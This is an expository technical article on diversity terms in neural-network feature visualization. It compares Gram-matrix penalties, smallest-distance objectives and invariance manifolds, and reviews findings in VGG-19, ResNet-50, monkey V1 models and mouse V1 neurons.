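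A and B have the same Gram matrix, so their cosine is 1 and the term treats them as copies. For A and D, the lists are (2, 0, 0, 2) and (2, 2, 2, 2). Their dot product is 8 and their lengths are $\sqrt{8}$ and 4, which gives

$$s_{AD} = \frac{8}{4\sqrt{8}} \approx 0.71.$$

D contains exactly as much of each feature as A does. The only relevant difference is that the two features occur together in D and alternate in A.

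Penalizing similarity between the responses themselves would reverse the ranking of the pairs. Written as lists of eight responses, A and B have a cosine of 0, because they never respond in the same place, while A and D have a cosine of 0.5. Four copies of one picture in four positions could therefore avoid the penalty. Penalizing similarity between Gram matrices prevents this and directs the search towards new features or new combinations of features.

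The diversity term cannot reveal invariance to position. For a complex cell whose patch contains several stripes, shifting the stripes hardly changes the sums over positions in the Gram matrix, so patches of different phases have nearly the same matrix. The term therefore does not push the search to show more than one of them.

Real networks are slightly more sensitive to position than the example. Gatys and colleagues noticed that a yellow box near the bottom left corner of a source image reappeared near the same corner of the generated textures. They found channels in VGG-19 that respond only along the edges of the image, and suspected that the cause was the zeros the network adds around its input at each layer. Moving a pattern towards the border can therefore change the Gram matrix somewhat.

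### Lucid, Lucent and the sign of the term

One of the published examples optimizes four images of 128 × 128 pixels for channel 9 of the layer mixed5a. Its objective in Lucid is `channel("mixed5a_pre_relu", 9) - 1e2*diversity("mixed5a")`, so $\lambda$ is 100, and the search runs for 512 steps. The program reads the channel before ReLU, presumably because a channel that ReLU has set to zero passes no gradient back and the search could not start. It computes the Gram matrices in the same layer after ReLU.

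Lucid maximizes its objective, so subtracting `diversity` produces variety only if that function returns the similarity of the images, despite its name. A question on the PyTorch forum, *How to penalize cosine similarity using torch.nn.CosineSimilarity?*, gives the whole calculation in a few lines. The code turns each channel's map into a list, multiplies the table of lists by its transpose to get the Gram matrix, scales the matrix to length 1, adds up the products over all ordered pairs of images and divides by the number of images. It then puts a minus sign in front and stores the result as `loss`. PyTorch programs normally minimize a loss, and minimizing this one by itself would make the images more alike. The sign can cause mistakes, so anyone who copies the term has to check whether the program maximizes or minimizes its objective, and whether it adds or subtracts the term.

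Dividing by the number of images also caps the penalty. With four images, each one has three partners, so the sum after division is at most 3. The penalty in the mixed5a example is then at most 300, assuming that Lucid scales the term as the PyTorch code does. The final score of that run was about 745, so the activation part must have been between 745 and 1,045, much larger than the penalty. For a channel whose responses reach only about 10, the same weight of 100 could make the penalty far larger than the activation. The notebook's weight is thus a setting for one channel and may give very different results on another channel or network.

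Volunteers maintain Lucid, which was written for TensorFlow 1 and does not support TensorFlow 2. Lucent also provides the penalty term, with the same default of 512 steps as Lucid.

### Curves, fur and balls in GoogLeNet

*Feature Visualization* illustrates the diversity term with several channels, which its captions call units. The simplest case is channel 97 of mixed4a, a layer in the middle of the network. Ordinary optimization produces one picture of curved shapes, while optimization with the diversity term produces four that differ visibly but are all curvy. The number of pictures is the batch size, so it does not show how many facets the channel has.

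Channel 143 of the same layer shows how a diverse set can correct an interpretation. The single optimized picture contains eyes, and all of its curved edges bend downwards. From this picture alone, someone might conclude that the channel detects the top of a dog's head. The diverse set includes pictures without eyes and one with edges that curve upwards. Olah and colleagues concluded that the channel responds mostly to the texture of fur. They checked this against photographs that activate the channel and found it broadly right. One photograph showed a spoon whose texture and colour resembled dog fur.

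The spoon is good evidence because it has no head, eyes or ears, so someone who believed the channel detected dog heads would not have expected it. It also did not come from the optimization. However, the check was informal. Olah and colleagues chose the channel as an illustration, judged the photographs by eye, and did not count how many of them they would have expected under each interpretation.

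In the deeper layer mixed5a, channel 9 responds to balls. The diverse set shows several types of ball, with quite different surfaces and colours. The pictures still have an obvious common theme, unlike those for the channel that responds to cats, foxes and cars.

The *Feature Visualization* appendix covers the layers from mixed3a to mixed5b. It recommends using diverse sets and photographs together from mixed4d onwards, where channels begin to react to unrelated concepts. In mixed5b, most pictures are collages that make little sense, and even recognizing a subject usually takes both the diverse set and the photographs.

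### Why unrelated features appear

Olah and colleagues acknowledged that the pressure to differ can bring unrelated features, such as eyes, into the pictures. This follows from the formula. Suppose that two images contain the feature of the target channel to the same extent, so that the channel's diagonal entry is $t$ in both Gram matrices, and that they have no other active channel in common. If the remaining entries of each matrix have length $r$, the similarity is

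$$s = \frac{t^2}{t^2 + r^2}.$$

When the images contain only the target feature, $r$ is 0 and the similarity is 1. When $r$ equals $t$, the similarity falls to 0.5. The search can therefore lower the similarity by adding to each image something the others lack, even if the addition has nothing to do with the target channel. The activation term penalizes only additions that reduce the channel's response, so an eye in a part of the image that contributes little to that response is barely penalized.

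This calculation applies when the program compares images in the layer that contains the target channel, as the mixed5a code does. In that layer, the two parts of the objective also conflict directly, because a target channel that responds strongly in every image raises the same diagonal entry in every matrix.

Eyes may be a frequent addition because the network has channels for them. One channel that the appendix picks out in mixed4a responds to dog eyes, so a small drawing of an eye can change that layer's Gram matrix considerably. This is a guess, and Olah and colleagues don't explain why eyes in particular appear.

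Because of this fault, a feature that appears in only one picture may be an artefact of the diversity term. A feature's absence is more informative if the picture still activates the channel strongly, because the channel can evidently activate without that feature. The correction of the dog head reading relied on missing eyes, which is one reason to trust the correction. Applying this reasoning in general requires reporting each picture's activation next to it.

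### Why the balls stay mixed

Olah and colleagues also regretted that the set for the ball channel did not clearly separate footballs from golf balls or tennis balls. The activation term is partly responsible. As Lucent's *Native Objectives* explains, the channel objective averages the response over all positions, so the best image repeats the feature throughout. Each picture contains many balls, and the objective does not require them to match.

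The diversity term favours separation, but only through the totals for each image. Suppose one channel responds only to golf balls and another only to tennis balls, and two images contain four balls each. If both images contain two of each kind, their similarity is 1. If one has three golf balls and a tennis ball and the other has the reverse, it is 0.6. Complete separation would bring it to 0. Two pure images therefore score best, but much of the improvement is available while both images are still mixed. Separating them further requires turning one kind of ball into another, and the forms in between may activate the target channel less.

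Blending features can also lower the similarity. In the example above, images A and D contained the same two features, side by side in A and in the same places in D, and this difference alone reduced the cosine to 0.71. A ball with the dimples of a golf ball and the colour of a tennis ball would likewise count as new. The objective does not include human categories such as sports, so it does not favour a real ball over a blend.

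Optimizing a single unit at the centre of the layer would probably reduce the mixing within a picture, because the program would then need only one ball. The *Feature Visualization* appendix recommends looking at single units from mixed4c onwards, where features become more complex, but it does not relate this to the diversity term.

### What the choice of layer changes

The program can compute the Gram matrices in any layer, and the choice of layer determines what counts as a difference. Gatys and colleagues generated textures by matching Gram matrices in more and more layers of VGG-19. When they matched only the lowest layer, the textures had little structure and looked close to noise. Each further layer added larger structures, because units in later layers cover more of the image. A diversity term should therefore produce differences in colour and fine texture when applied to an early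 layer, and in larger patterns and objects when applied to a late one.

The word "style" is misleading for late layers. Gatys and colleagues trained a linear classifier to name the object in a photograph from Gram matrices alone. Using the last pooling layer, the classifier had the correct class among its five best guesses for 87.7% of the validation photographs, compared with 88.6% for the complete network. Leaving out positions therefore removed hardly any information about which object a photograph shows. This helps explain why a term borrowed from style transfer can produce different kinds of ball in mixed5a.

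The same experiments suggest that the term will work better in some networks than in others. Texture synthesis failed in a VGG network with random weights. In a network much like AlexNet, the textures were worse and had a grid pattern over them. If a network's Gram matrices describe textures poorly, differences between those matrices probably describe visible variety poorly too, but this is an inference from texture synthesis to feature visualization.

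*Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues, 2026) measured how well Gram matrices agree with human judgements of texture. The study used 5,640 images that people had sorted into 47 classes, such as "striped" or "woven". It computed the images' Gram matrices in five layers of each of 12 networks and used a clustering algorithm to form 47 groups. If the groups had matched the human classes perfectly, an image's group would have given about 5.5 bits of information about its class. The best result was about 2.7 bits, which is what a perfect division into six or seven equally large groups would give. Agreement rose with depth and was highest in the last of the five layers for most networks. Networks that better predict brain activity and human behaviour in object recognition did not agree better with the human texture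 classes.

So two images can have quite different Gram matrices and still look like the same kind of texture to a person, and the reverse can also happen. The result supports using a later layer when the aim is variety that people will recognize. It doesn't transfer exactly, because de Paolis and colleagues measured the straight-line distance between matrices rather than the cosine, and used internet photographs rather than optimized images.

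### The weight and other forms of the term

The diversity weight acts like the balance between content and style in style transfer. When Gatys and colleagues strongly emphasized style, hardly anything of the photograph remained. A diversity weight near zero gives the same pictures as ordinary restarts, and a very large one gives pictures that differ but no longer excite the channel. *Feature Visualization* gives no rule for choosing a value in between, and its objective sets no minimum for the activation. The right weight also depends on the number of images, because the published formula counts each image's activation once but penalizes its similarity to every other image. A weight that suits a batch of four therefore emphasizes diversity more in a batch of ten.

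Olah and colleagues noted that the term could take many forms and that they did not yet understand the benefits of each. One form they mentioned penalizes the cosine similarity of the examples directly. The 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues describes Olah and colleagues' method as measuring cosine similarity between pixels, but this differs from the published formula and would count a shifted copy as a new image. *Network Inversion and Its Applications* (2024) applies a direct penalty to the features of the last fully connected layers to vary the images generated for each class of four small datasets. Those layers have no spatial positions, so shifted copies are less of a problem. The method also uses a Gram matrix to push the features of different images towards orthogonality. The rows and columns of this matrix represent images, whereas those in Olah and colleagues' matrix represent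 channels.

Simpler descriptions might work as well as the full Gram matrix. Gatys and colleagues cut their texture description from about 852,000 numbers to about 177,000 with hardly any loss of quality. Even the 1,024 average channel responses from five layers, which don't record which features coincide, produced interesting textures. A diversity term that compared these averages would not reward blends that only put two familiar features in the same place. Testing this would require comparing several diversity terms on the same channels at the same activation, using people or photographs to determine how many real facets each term finds. *Feature Visualization* shows too few channels to settle this. In 2019, Nguyen and colleagues still listed the right measure of difference and the right amount of it as open questions.

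Adding up the similarities of all pairs can favor a batch that contains duplicates, whichever description the term uses. Suppose two of four images are identical and every other pair has a similarity of 0. Counting each pair once, the total is 1. If all six pairs instead have a similarity of 0.2, the total is 1.2, so the batch with the duplicate is penalized less. Cadena and colleagues, who developed a similar method at about the same time, avoided this by rewarding the distance between the two closest images.

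## Maximizing the smallest distance between images

Cadena and colleagues reward only the distance between the two closest images, so a batch with duplicates gets no reward for diversity. They also replace the fixed diversity weight with a rule that limits how much activation a diverse set may lose.

### The objective and the search

For a batch of images $x_1,\dots,x_n$, the program maximizes

$$L=\sum_{i} a(x_i)+\alpha\sum_{i}\log P(x_i)+\lambda\min_{i\neq j} d(x_i,x_j).$$

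Maximizing the sum of the activations $a(x_i)$ is ordinary activation maximization, carried out for all images at once. $P(x_i)$ is the probability that PixelCNN++, a model of natural images, assigns to each image. The model predicts each pixel from the pixels before it and multiplies these probabilities. Noisy images get a low probability, so this term acts as a regularizer. Cadena and colleagues chose PixelCNN++ because it can score patches of any size, and used a copy trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs. They set $\alpha$ to 0.0005 after inspecting images from a trial experiment and used that value throughout. The logarithm of $P$ is a sum over pixels, so the same $\alpha$ may constrain larger patches more than smaller ones.

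The distance between two images is

$$d(x_i,x_j)=\lVert F(x_i)-F(x_j)\rVert_2,$$

where $F(x)$ lists the responses of every channel at every position in the convolutional layer before the unit's own. Cadena and colleagues used this layer rather than the pixels to encourage differences that people would find interesting.

The published sets contain six images per unit. Each image starts as white noise and is the same size as the unit's receptive field, the part of the picture that can affect the unit. The program fixes the norm of each image at half the average norm of ImageNet patches of that size, because the optimized patterns tend to fill only the centre. The fixed norm also prevents two images from differing merely in contrast. The search uses Adam, a common version of gradient ascent that adapts the step size for each pixel, with a learning rate of 0.1. It stops when the objective no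 longer improves, or after 1,000 steps. To suppress fine noise, the program divides the gradient's component at each spatial frequency $f$ by $\sqrt{f}$.

At each step, the diversity term pushes only the two closest images apart. The activation and the image model alone determine how the others change, until another pair becomes the closest. Random starts are still necessary because the term has no direction in which to push two identical images apart.

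### Setting the strength of the diversity term

Cadena and colleagues repeated the search with values of $\lambda$ that doubled from 0.02 to 20.48. For each unit, they kept the largest $\lambda$ at which the batch's average activation stayed above a threshold. The threshold was a percentage of the activation that the search reaches without the diversity term, 80% for a model complex cell and 90% for units in image networks.

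The threshold is a share of each unit's own maximum, so this rule adjusts to how strongly the unit responds, which a fixed weight does not. But the doubling makes the search coarse. If one value passes and the next fails, the true limit could be almost twice the value that Cadena and colleagues kept.

Cadena and colleagues first tested the method on the pooled model of a complex cell, for which they knew that a good set should contain stripes of every phase. In their published figures, most of the six phases coincided at a $\lambda$ of 0, while a $\lambda$ of 2 spread them evenly around the full circle. A $\lambda$ of 10 produced images that no longer suited the cell. The smallest distance rose with little loss of activation until about 80% of the maximum, and beyond that point the images deteriorated. A simple cell showed no comparable range in which the images could move apart with little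 loss of activation.

Cadena and colleagues based the 80% threshold on a cell whose range of responses they knew because they had built it themselves. For a trained network, where that range is unknown, they chose 90% after looking at how activation fell as distance grew for all the units of one layer. This is a reasonable convention, but a different threshold would give a different set of images.

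A threshold on the average also allows weak images into the set. If five images reach 100% of the maximum and the sixth only 40%, the average is 90%. The weak image may be the most unusual of the six, and a reader could mistake it for an important facet. The plot for the model complex cell would reveal such a case because it shows the lowest activation in the batch, but the selection rule uses the average.

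Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, adapted the method to models of mouse neurons and set a minimum for every image. Their program minimizes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max\left(0.85-\frac{r_i}{r_{\text{best}}},\,0\right)-\lambda\min_{i\neq j}d(x_i,x_j),$$

where $r_i$ is the neuron's predicted response to image $i$ and $r_{\text{best}}$ its response to the single best image. An image below 85% of the best response incurs a penalty, but one above 85% earns nothing more by exciting the neuron further. It can use the rest of its freedom to move away from the other images. In the objective of Cadena and colleagues, every image continues to gain from a higher activation and so is always drawn towards the peak.

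The penalty alone doesn't guarantee that every image stays above 85%, since a large $\lambda$ could outweigh it. Ding and colleagues therefore tried many closely spaced values of $\lambda$ and chose the largest one for which all the images stayed above 85%.

Suppose that a complex cell's response varies as a cosine between 80% and 100% of its maximum as the phase changes. Images at six evenly spaced phases average 90%, which just meets a 90% threshold on the average response. If every image must instead reach 85%, only phases within 120° of the best one qualify, so the set leaves out a third of the phases. Setting a minimum for each image keeps out weak images, but in this example it also makes the cell look less invariant than it is.

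The opposite mistake is possible too, because a unit without special invariance still responds strongly when the image varies a little. The response of the simple cell described earlier is proportional to $\cos\varphi$, and stays above 90% of its maximum for phases up to 26° on either side of the best one. Any threshold below 100% therefore allows some distance between the images. To judge whether the distance is large, one has to compare it with the distance for a unit known to lack the invariance. Ding and colleagues do this with an index that is 0 for an ideal simple cell and 1 for an ideal complex cell.

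### Smallest or average distance

Cadena and colleagues argued that an objective must use the smallest distance between images rather than the average. Their example is the energy model, which responds equally to every phase, so its best images form a circle. They wrote that the average distance is largest when half the images are at one phase and half are at the opposite phase. This would give an average of 90°, whereas evenly spaced images would have a smaller average for any batch of more than four. If that were right, maximizing the average would produce two groups of duplicates.

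A simple calculation, which is not in their paper, contradicts the example. Six images form 15 pairs. With three images at each of two opposite phases, nine pairs are 180° apart and six are 0° apart, so the average is $9\times180/15=108$°. With even spacing, six pairs are 60° apart, six are 120° apart and three are 180° apart, so the average is again 108°. The two arrangements have the same average distance for every even number of images.

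The average is 90° if it includes each image's distance from itself. The condition of more than four images probably comes from comparing 90° with $360°/n$, which is the gap between neighbours, not the average over all pairs.

The result also depends on how one measures distance on the circle. Patches with equal contrast but different phases also lie on a circle in pixel space, and the Euclidean distance between two of them is the length of the straight line connecting them. The table compares the two arrangements for six images on a circle of radius 1, and also includes a line segment of length 1.

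| Shape and measure | Average, two groups | Average, even spacing | Smallest, two groups | Smallest, even spacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, angle | 108° | 108° | 0° | 60° |
| Circle, straight line | 1.20 | 1.49 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Circle, squared straight line | 2.40 | 2.40 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Segment | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.20 |

Averaging straight-line distances favours even spacing, which is the opposite of what the paper claims. Averaging angles or squared distances favours neither arrangement.

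The claim does hold on the segment, where two groups at the ends have an average distance of 0.60 and evenly spaced images have only 0.47. A segment naturally represents a unit that tolerates a limited range of some property, such as sizes from small to large. Maximizing the average distance would produce three copies of the smallest acceptable pattern and three of the largest, with nothing in between. A reader might then conclude that the unit responds to two separate sizes.

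So the advice to use the smallest distance is sound even though the example is wrong. Maximizing it favors even spacing in every row of the table, which matters because nobody knows beforehand whether a unit's best images form a circle, a segment or something more complicated. Ding and colleagues likewise kept the smallest distance to prevent the images from clustering.

Using the smallest distance has two weaknesses. First, if the two closest images can't move further apart without losing activation, their distance fixes the diversity term for the whole batch. The other images can then drift closer together without lowering the diversity term, until one of their distances becomes the smallest. Second, the sum of the activations grows with the number of images while the diversity term remains a single distance, so a given $\lambda$ has less effect in a larger batch. Choosing $\lambda$ by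 an activation threshold largely corrects for this effect of batch size. The Gram-matrix method has the opposite problem because its diversity term sums over all pairs.

The smallest distance is also poorly suited to comparing sets of different sizes. Six evenly spaced images on the circle are at least 1.00 apart, while twenty are at least 0.31 apart, although both sets cover every phase. The average straight-line distance falls much less, from 1.49 to 1.34. Ding and colleagues combine the advantages of both measures by maximizing the smallest distance among 20 images but using the average distance for their index. Cadena and colleagues measured a unit's invariance by the smallest distance at the chosen $\lambda$, which works because the sets they compare are the same size.

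### Shifts count as differences

The distance used by Cadena and colleagues compares the responses position by position, unlike the Gram-matrix term of *Feature Visualization*. In the earlier example with two channels and four positions, the Gram-matrix term treated image A and its shifted copy B as identical. However, all eight of their responses differ by 1, so their Euclidean distance is $\sqrt{8}\approx2.83$. The shifted copy is therefore farther from A than image D, which combined the same features in a new way and is at a distance of 2.

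This measure treats images of the same pattern in different places as far apart. That is an advantage in a study of phase invariance, where the method needs to find stripes in different places. It could be a drawback in a study of which kinds of object excite a late unit, because the method could produce six pictures of the same ball in six places if the unit tolerates the shifts.

The Euclidean distance, unlike the cosine, also depends on the overall strength of the responses, so a search can increase the distance by changing that strength. Fixing the image norm limits this but doesn't prevent it, because some patterns excite the preceding layer more than others at the same contrast.

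Measuring distance in the preceding layer may also hide invariance that arose in earlier layers. If the units in the preceding layer are already insensitive to phase, two patches of different phase produce nearly the same responses there and count as nearly the same image. The diversity term then does little to make both appear, although both activate the unit under study. It mainly brings out differences that change the unit's input but have little effect on its response. Pixel distance avoids this problem, but it also rewards differences that nobody would regard as a new facet, such as a change of brightness.

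### One position or the whole channel

Cadena and colleagues made each image exactly the size of the receptive field because they optimized a single unit rather than a whole channel.

Each unit in a channel of simple cells responds only when a light stripe falls at a particular place in its own receptive field. An image filled with stripes excites many of these units, and shifting the stripes excites others instead, so the channel's average stays about the same, as it would for a channel of complex cells. An experimenter who looked only at channel averages would conclude that both channels are insensitive to phase, even though each simple cell is sensitive to it.

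Optimizing a channel can also hide the shape that a unit detects. Cadena and colleagues describe a unit in VGG-19 whose best image contains a circular pattern at the top right, with rays pointing towards the bottom left. They then optimized an image twice as large as the receptive field to maximize the unit's average activation across all crops, which is close to maximizing the channel. The result looked like a field of slanted edges, without the circle. A circle with rays in the right place for one crop is in the wrong place for neighboring crops, so the optimization produces a texture that activates the unit moderately well in all of them.

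A channel image is still useful for finding which texture excites a filter wherever it occurs. Cadena and colleagues used this larger image to test for phase invariance. If crops from it excite the unit about as strongly as the individually optimized images do, its response doesn't depend on exact position.

### How far apart, and by which measure

Nguyen and colleagues (2019) left open how different the images should be and how to measure that difference. Cadena and colleagues in effect answer the first question with an activation threshold. The images should be as far apart as possible without losing more than, say, 10% of the activation. This replaces an arbitrary distance with a loss that has the same meaning for every unit. The threshold is still a choice, because nothing in the network makes 90% the boundary between a strong response and a weak one.

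*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) treats distance and activation as separate objectives instead of combining them into one score. Its method, Stretch-and-Squeeze, starts from a reference image, normally the one that activates the unit most, and looks for images that are far from it in a chosen layer but change the unit's activation as little as possible. An evolutionary algorithm varies the input of an image generator and keeps the candidates that no other candidate beats on both objectives. These candidates form a Pareto front, along which greater distance always comes with a larger change in activation.

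This method needs no $\lambda$, but someone must still decide which part of the front is acceptable. For 77 class units of a version of ResNet50 trained to resist small adversarial changes, the images that Tausani and colleagues found lost 34% of the activation on average. They considered this a minor drop, but the images would fail the activation thresholds of 80% to 90% used elsewhere.

Distance from a reference doesn't ensure variety among the images either. Tausani and colleagues ran the search ten times per unit from different random starts, but the objective didn't prevent the runs from producing the same image. An ideal complex cell responds equally to patches that differ only in phase, and the one furthest from the reference in pixels has the opposite phase. Ten perfect searches restricted to these patches would all return that one and miss the phases in between. Maximizing the smallest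 distance between any two images avoids this.

The same experiments provide the clearest evidence of how the choice of metric affects the images. Tausani and colleagues kept the class units of ResNet50 as targets and measured distance at three stages of the network. The images differed from the reference mainly in brightness and contrast with pixel distance, in texture with distance in a middle layer, and in pose with distance in a late layer. A set of images therefore shows variation that the unit tolerates and the metric emphasizes. If a set contains no changes of pose, the unit may be sensitive to pose, or changing the pose may have added too little to the measured distance.

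Pixel distance worked well enough for Ding and colleagues, partly because they fixed the average brightness and contrast of every image, which ruled out the easiest ways to increase the distance. They also counted only pixels inside a mask around the best image, so changes outside the area that matters to the neuron did not count.

They then repeated the procedure with a different metric, the correlation between the predicted responses of all the recorded neurons. In separate tests they changed the starting images, the predictive model and the method of synthesis. Across 97 neurons, the new sets were about as diverse as the neuron's original set and resembled it more than they resembled other neurons' sets. This is reassuring, but it is a low standard, because sets can meet it even if different metrics reveal different invariances of the same neuron. Tausani and colleagues' findings may differ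 because a class unit lies at the end of a deep network, where many more kinds of variation can leave the response unchanged.

The starting images can also affect which facets the search finds. Ding and colleagues normally started from 20 noisy copies of the best image, which suits a continuous range of good stimuli around it. A separate facet would be hard to find this way if the search could reach it only through images that excite the neuron weakly. They also repeated the search from pure noise, which is a useful check, though random starts can miss facets too.

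A batch contains a fixed number of images, whichever distance is used. In *Learning and aligning single-neuron invariance manifolds in visual cortex*, Bashiri, Baroni and colleagues object that a finite set gives only isolated samples from a continuous manifold, the whole connected range of images that a neuron responds to similarly. For example, finding six phases of a striped patch that activate a neuron doesn't show that the phases between them activate it equally well.

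In *Learning invariance manifolds of visual sensory neurons*, Baroni, Bashiri and colleagues directly learn a continuous range of images that strongly activate a neuron. A small network receives a position on a line or a two-dimensional sheet and draws the corresponding image. Training keeps the neuron's predicted response high while making images from neighbouring positions similar and images from distant positions different. Moving along the line then changes the image gradually, for example by shifting stripes through all their phases. Ding and colleagues used a version of this approach as one of their checks.

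This removes the need to choose how far apart a few images should be, but it adds other settings. Ding and colleagues had to choose one or two dimensions, decide which positions counted as neighbours, and stop training when the average response passed 85% of the best response and the weakest passed 75%. A continuous line also suits invariance better than polysemanticity. If a unit responds to cats and cars but to nothing in between, a line joining them must pass through images that activate the unit weakly, whereas a batch can contain some of each.

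## Invariances found in networks and in visual cortex

Cadena and colleagues used the smallest distance between any two images in a set to compare how much variation different units tolerate. They applied this measure to the early layers of two image networks and to a model of neurons in monkey visual cortex. Later studies used the method in living mice, or replaced the finite set with a continuous family of images.

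### What training adds in VGG-19

Cadena and colleagues studied the early layers of VGG-19 because they had previously found that the layers around conv3_1, the first convolutional layer of the third block, best predicted the activity of neurons in a monkey's primary visual cortex (V1). Many of those neurons are complex cells, which tolerate changes of phase, so the researchers expected some units in these layers to do the same.

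They produced a set of images for one unit from each of the 256 channels of conv3_1. At the 90% activation threshold, the diversity term at least doubled the smallest distance between images in a set compared with ordinary restarts, and increased it up to 100-fold for some units.

The architecture alone might produce such a range, so they repeated the search on a network with the same layers but random weights. They scaled the activations and distances in both networks so that each equalled 1 without the diversity term. For the same loss of activation, the images were much further apart for all 256 trained units than for units with random weights. This held in all seven layers they examined, from conv1_2 to conv3_4. They concluded that the network learns these invariances in training.

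The size of the increase is harder to interpret, because it depends on where the restarts ended. For the pooled complex cell, most restarts reach the same patch, so the distance between them is close to zero and any spread is a very large relative increase. For the energy model, the restarts may already differ, so the increase may be small even though the invariance is complete. A 100-fold increase therefore doesn't make a unit 50 times as invariant as one with a twofold increase. In the random network too, a small increase could mean that the restarts were already varied. Comparing the unscaled distances would help to rule this out.

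### Texture units and shape units

For example, the sets revealed different invariances in two units of conv3_1. One responds to a dark grid on a brighter background. The grid can be shifted or rotated and the background can be any colour, but the spacing and colour of the lines matter. The other responds to a circular shape in the lower half of its receptive field. The circle has to stay there, but its size and colours can vary. Cadena and colleagues call units like the first texture detectors and units like the second shape detectors.

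They devised two measures to place every unit between these extremes. The first, the shift invariance index, uses crops from the larger picture that they optimized for the unit's average activation across all positions. The index is the unit's average activation to these crops divided by its average activation to its diverse set, so it is close to 1 for a complex cell. For a simple cell, the average of $\max(0,\cos\varphi)$ over all phases is $1/\pi$, so the index would be roughly a third.

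The second measure, the linear combination index, uses averages of images. Six images form 15 pairs. The program averages each pair pixel by pixel, restores the contrast, and divides the average activation of these blends by that of the original set. One might expect any blend of two images to be a poor stimulus, but stripes are an exception. If $\theta$ is the position across the stripes, then

$$\cos(\theta+\varphi_1)+\cos(\theta+\varphi_2)=2\cos\frac{\varphi_1-\varphi_2}{2}\,\cos\left(\theta+\frac{\varphi_1+\varphi_2}{2}\right).$$

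The sum of two patterns of stripes that differ only in phase is another pattern with the same stripe width and an intermediate phase. Its contrast is lower, but the program restores it, unless the phases are exactly opposite and the patterns cancel.

Cadena and colleagues built a model shape detector on this principle. It detects a top-left corner by combining two complex cells at fixed positions, one for the horizontal edge and one for the vertical edge. Each edge can shift slightly, and a blend of two good corners is usually another good corner. Texture detectors score low on this measure because blending two differently placed grids doesn't produce a clear grid.

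In many layers of VGG-19, and most clearly in the third block, units that scored high on one measure tended to score low on the other. Later layers also tended to be less shift-invariant. This trade-off between the measures doesn't follow from their definitions, since a complex cell scores high on both.

However, a high linear combination index doesn't establish tolerance to deformation. The images in a simple cell's set are nearly identical, so blending them produces nearly the same image. The table shows the scores that follow from these arguments.

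| Kind of unit | Shift invariance index | Linear combination index |
|---|---|---|
| Simple cell | Low | High |
| Complex cell | High | High |
| Texture detector | High | Low |
| Shape detector | Low | High |

A unit with hardly any invariance and a shape detector get the same pair of scores. To tell them apart, one must also know how much the images in the set differ from one another. So the trade-off in VGG-19 may partly reflect a contrast between texture detectors and units that tolerate little variation of any kind.

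### Few phase-invariant units in early ResNet-50

Cadena and colleagues then examined the early layers of ResNet-50, where the receptive fields are about as large as those they had studied in VGG-19. Both networks learned to classify ImageNet photographs about equally well, but ResNet-50 has skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the next few layers and add it to their output.

At the same threshold, the images in ResNet-50's sets differed less on average than those in VGG-19's. Practically no units had crops from the larger texture that resembled the individually optimized images, and the shift invariance indices were much lower. Blends of pairs still looked like the original images and activated the units strongly, which Cadena and colleagues took as a sign of widespread tolerance to local changes. But the sets were also less varied, so some of these units may be less invariant.

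The scarcity of phase-invariant units is the more reliable result, because the shift invariance index compares a unit's activations with one another. Distances are harder to compare between networks because they are measured differently in each one. Cadena and colleagues suggested that the difference could explain why VGG features work better than residual network features for texture synthesis and style transfer. They didn't test this, and the two networks differ in depth and other details besides the skip connections, so the cause is still unknown.

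### From monkey cortex to mouse cortex

Experimenters cannot compute how a living neuron's response would change with each pixel, so they usually record its responses to many pictures, train a network to predict them and optimize images for the network's prediction. Cadena and colleagues did this with a three-layer network fitted to recordings from monkey V1. The method recovered the known distinction between simple cells, which respond to a single phase, and complex cells, which respond to a range of phases.

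They also thought it likely that V1 cells have no other major invariances, because the search wasn't restricted to a particular kind of change and found nothing else. That goes further than the evidence, since the search can miss an invariance if the fitted network fails to reproduce it or if the change adds little to the chosen distance.

Ding and colleagues found another kind of invariance in mice. They showed 5,100 natural photographs to awake mice and recorded thousands of V1 neurons through a microscope, using a protein that glows when a neuron is active. Overnight they trained several networks on the recordings and used them to optimize images, which they showed to the mice the next day while recording the same neurons. For 33,714 neurons in 14 mice, the median correlation between predicted and recorded responses to new photographs was 0.71, after correction for noise in the recordings.

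For some neurons, the 20 images were nearly identical, as for simple cells. For a small number, they showed stripes of varying phase, as for complex cells. For others, they looked like different crops of a single texture. For many neurons, the images varied in only one part of the receptive field. These neurons responded to different crops of a texture in that part but required a fixed pattern in the rest. Ding and colleagues call this bipartite invariance. The neurons' diversity indices formed a continuous range between the values for simulated simple and complex cells.

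To test the description, they built two kinds of new images from it. The first filled the whole receptive field with crops of an optimized texture, following the larger-texture method used on VGG-19. The second kept part of the best image fixed and placed texture crops only in the variable part. In living mice, the full-texture images produced 31% of the response to the original diverse sets, and the two-part images produced 86%.

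Removing the variable part from the best image also reduced the response, to 33%, and removing the fixed part reduced it to 74%. The fixed part mattered more when it contained the wrong pattern. Replacing it with random pieces of photographs reduced the response to the two-part images to 55%. Other possible explanations, including eye movements, signals mixed from several neurons and a different sensitivity around the edge of the receptive field, didn't account for the division.

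In about 77% of neurons, the variable part preferred finer detail than the fixed part. Ding and colleagues therefore proposed that the neurons help detect object boundaries. Using photographs of birds with outlined shapes, they replaced the bird and background with stripes of different widths and orientations. The fitted networks predicted that 99.1% of neurons would respond most to a crop containing a boundary. Most simulated simple and complex cells preferred uniform stripes. The predicted responses don't establish that the mouse uses these neurons to separate objects from their surroundings.

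### How well the predictions held in living mice

Ding and colleagues tested their sets on 500 neurons in eight living mice. On average, the sets produced 75% of the response to the best image, below the 85% minimum in the fitted networks. They mostly chose neurons with varied sets for these experiments, but a further test on randomly selected neurons gave results consistent with the main findings.

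For 149 neurons, they also repeated individual images 20 times. Only 18.4% of the 1,490 images produced a response significantly below 85% of the best response. The agreement was weaker than this figure suggests, because a statistical test on noisy recordings often misses a real shortfall. From an analysis of the test's sensitivity, they estimated that typical responses to single images were between 64% and 73% of the best.

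The diverse set still produced much stronger responses than the comparison images. For comparison, Ding and colleagues altered the best image in random directions and looked for similar photographs. All these images were closer to the best image, pixel by pixel, than any member of the diverse set. Yet the altered images produced only 55% of the response to the diverse set, and the photographs 63%. The response therefore depends on the type of difference from the best image as well as its size.

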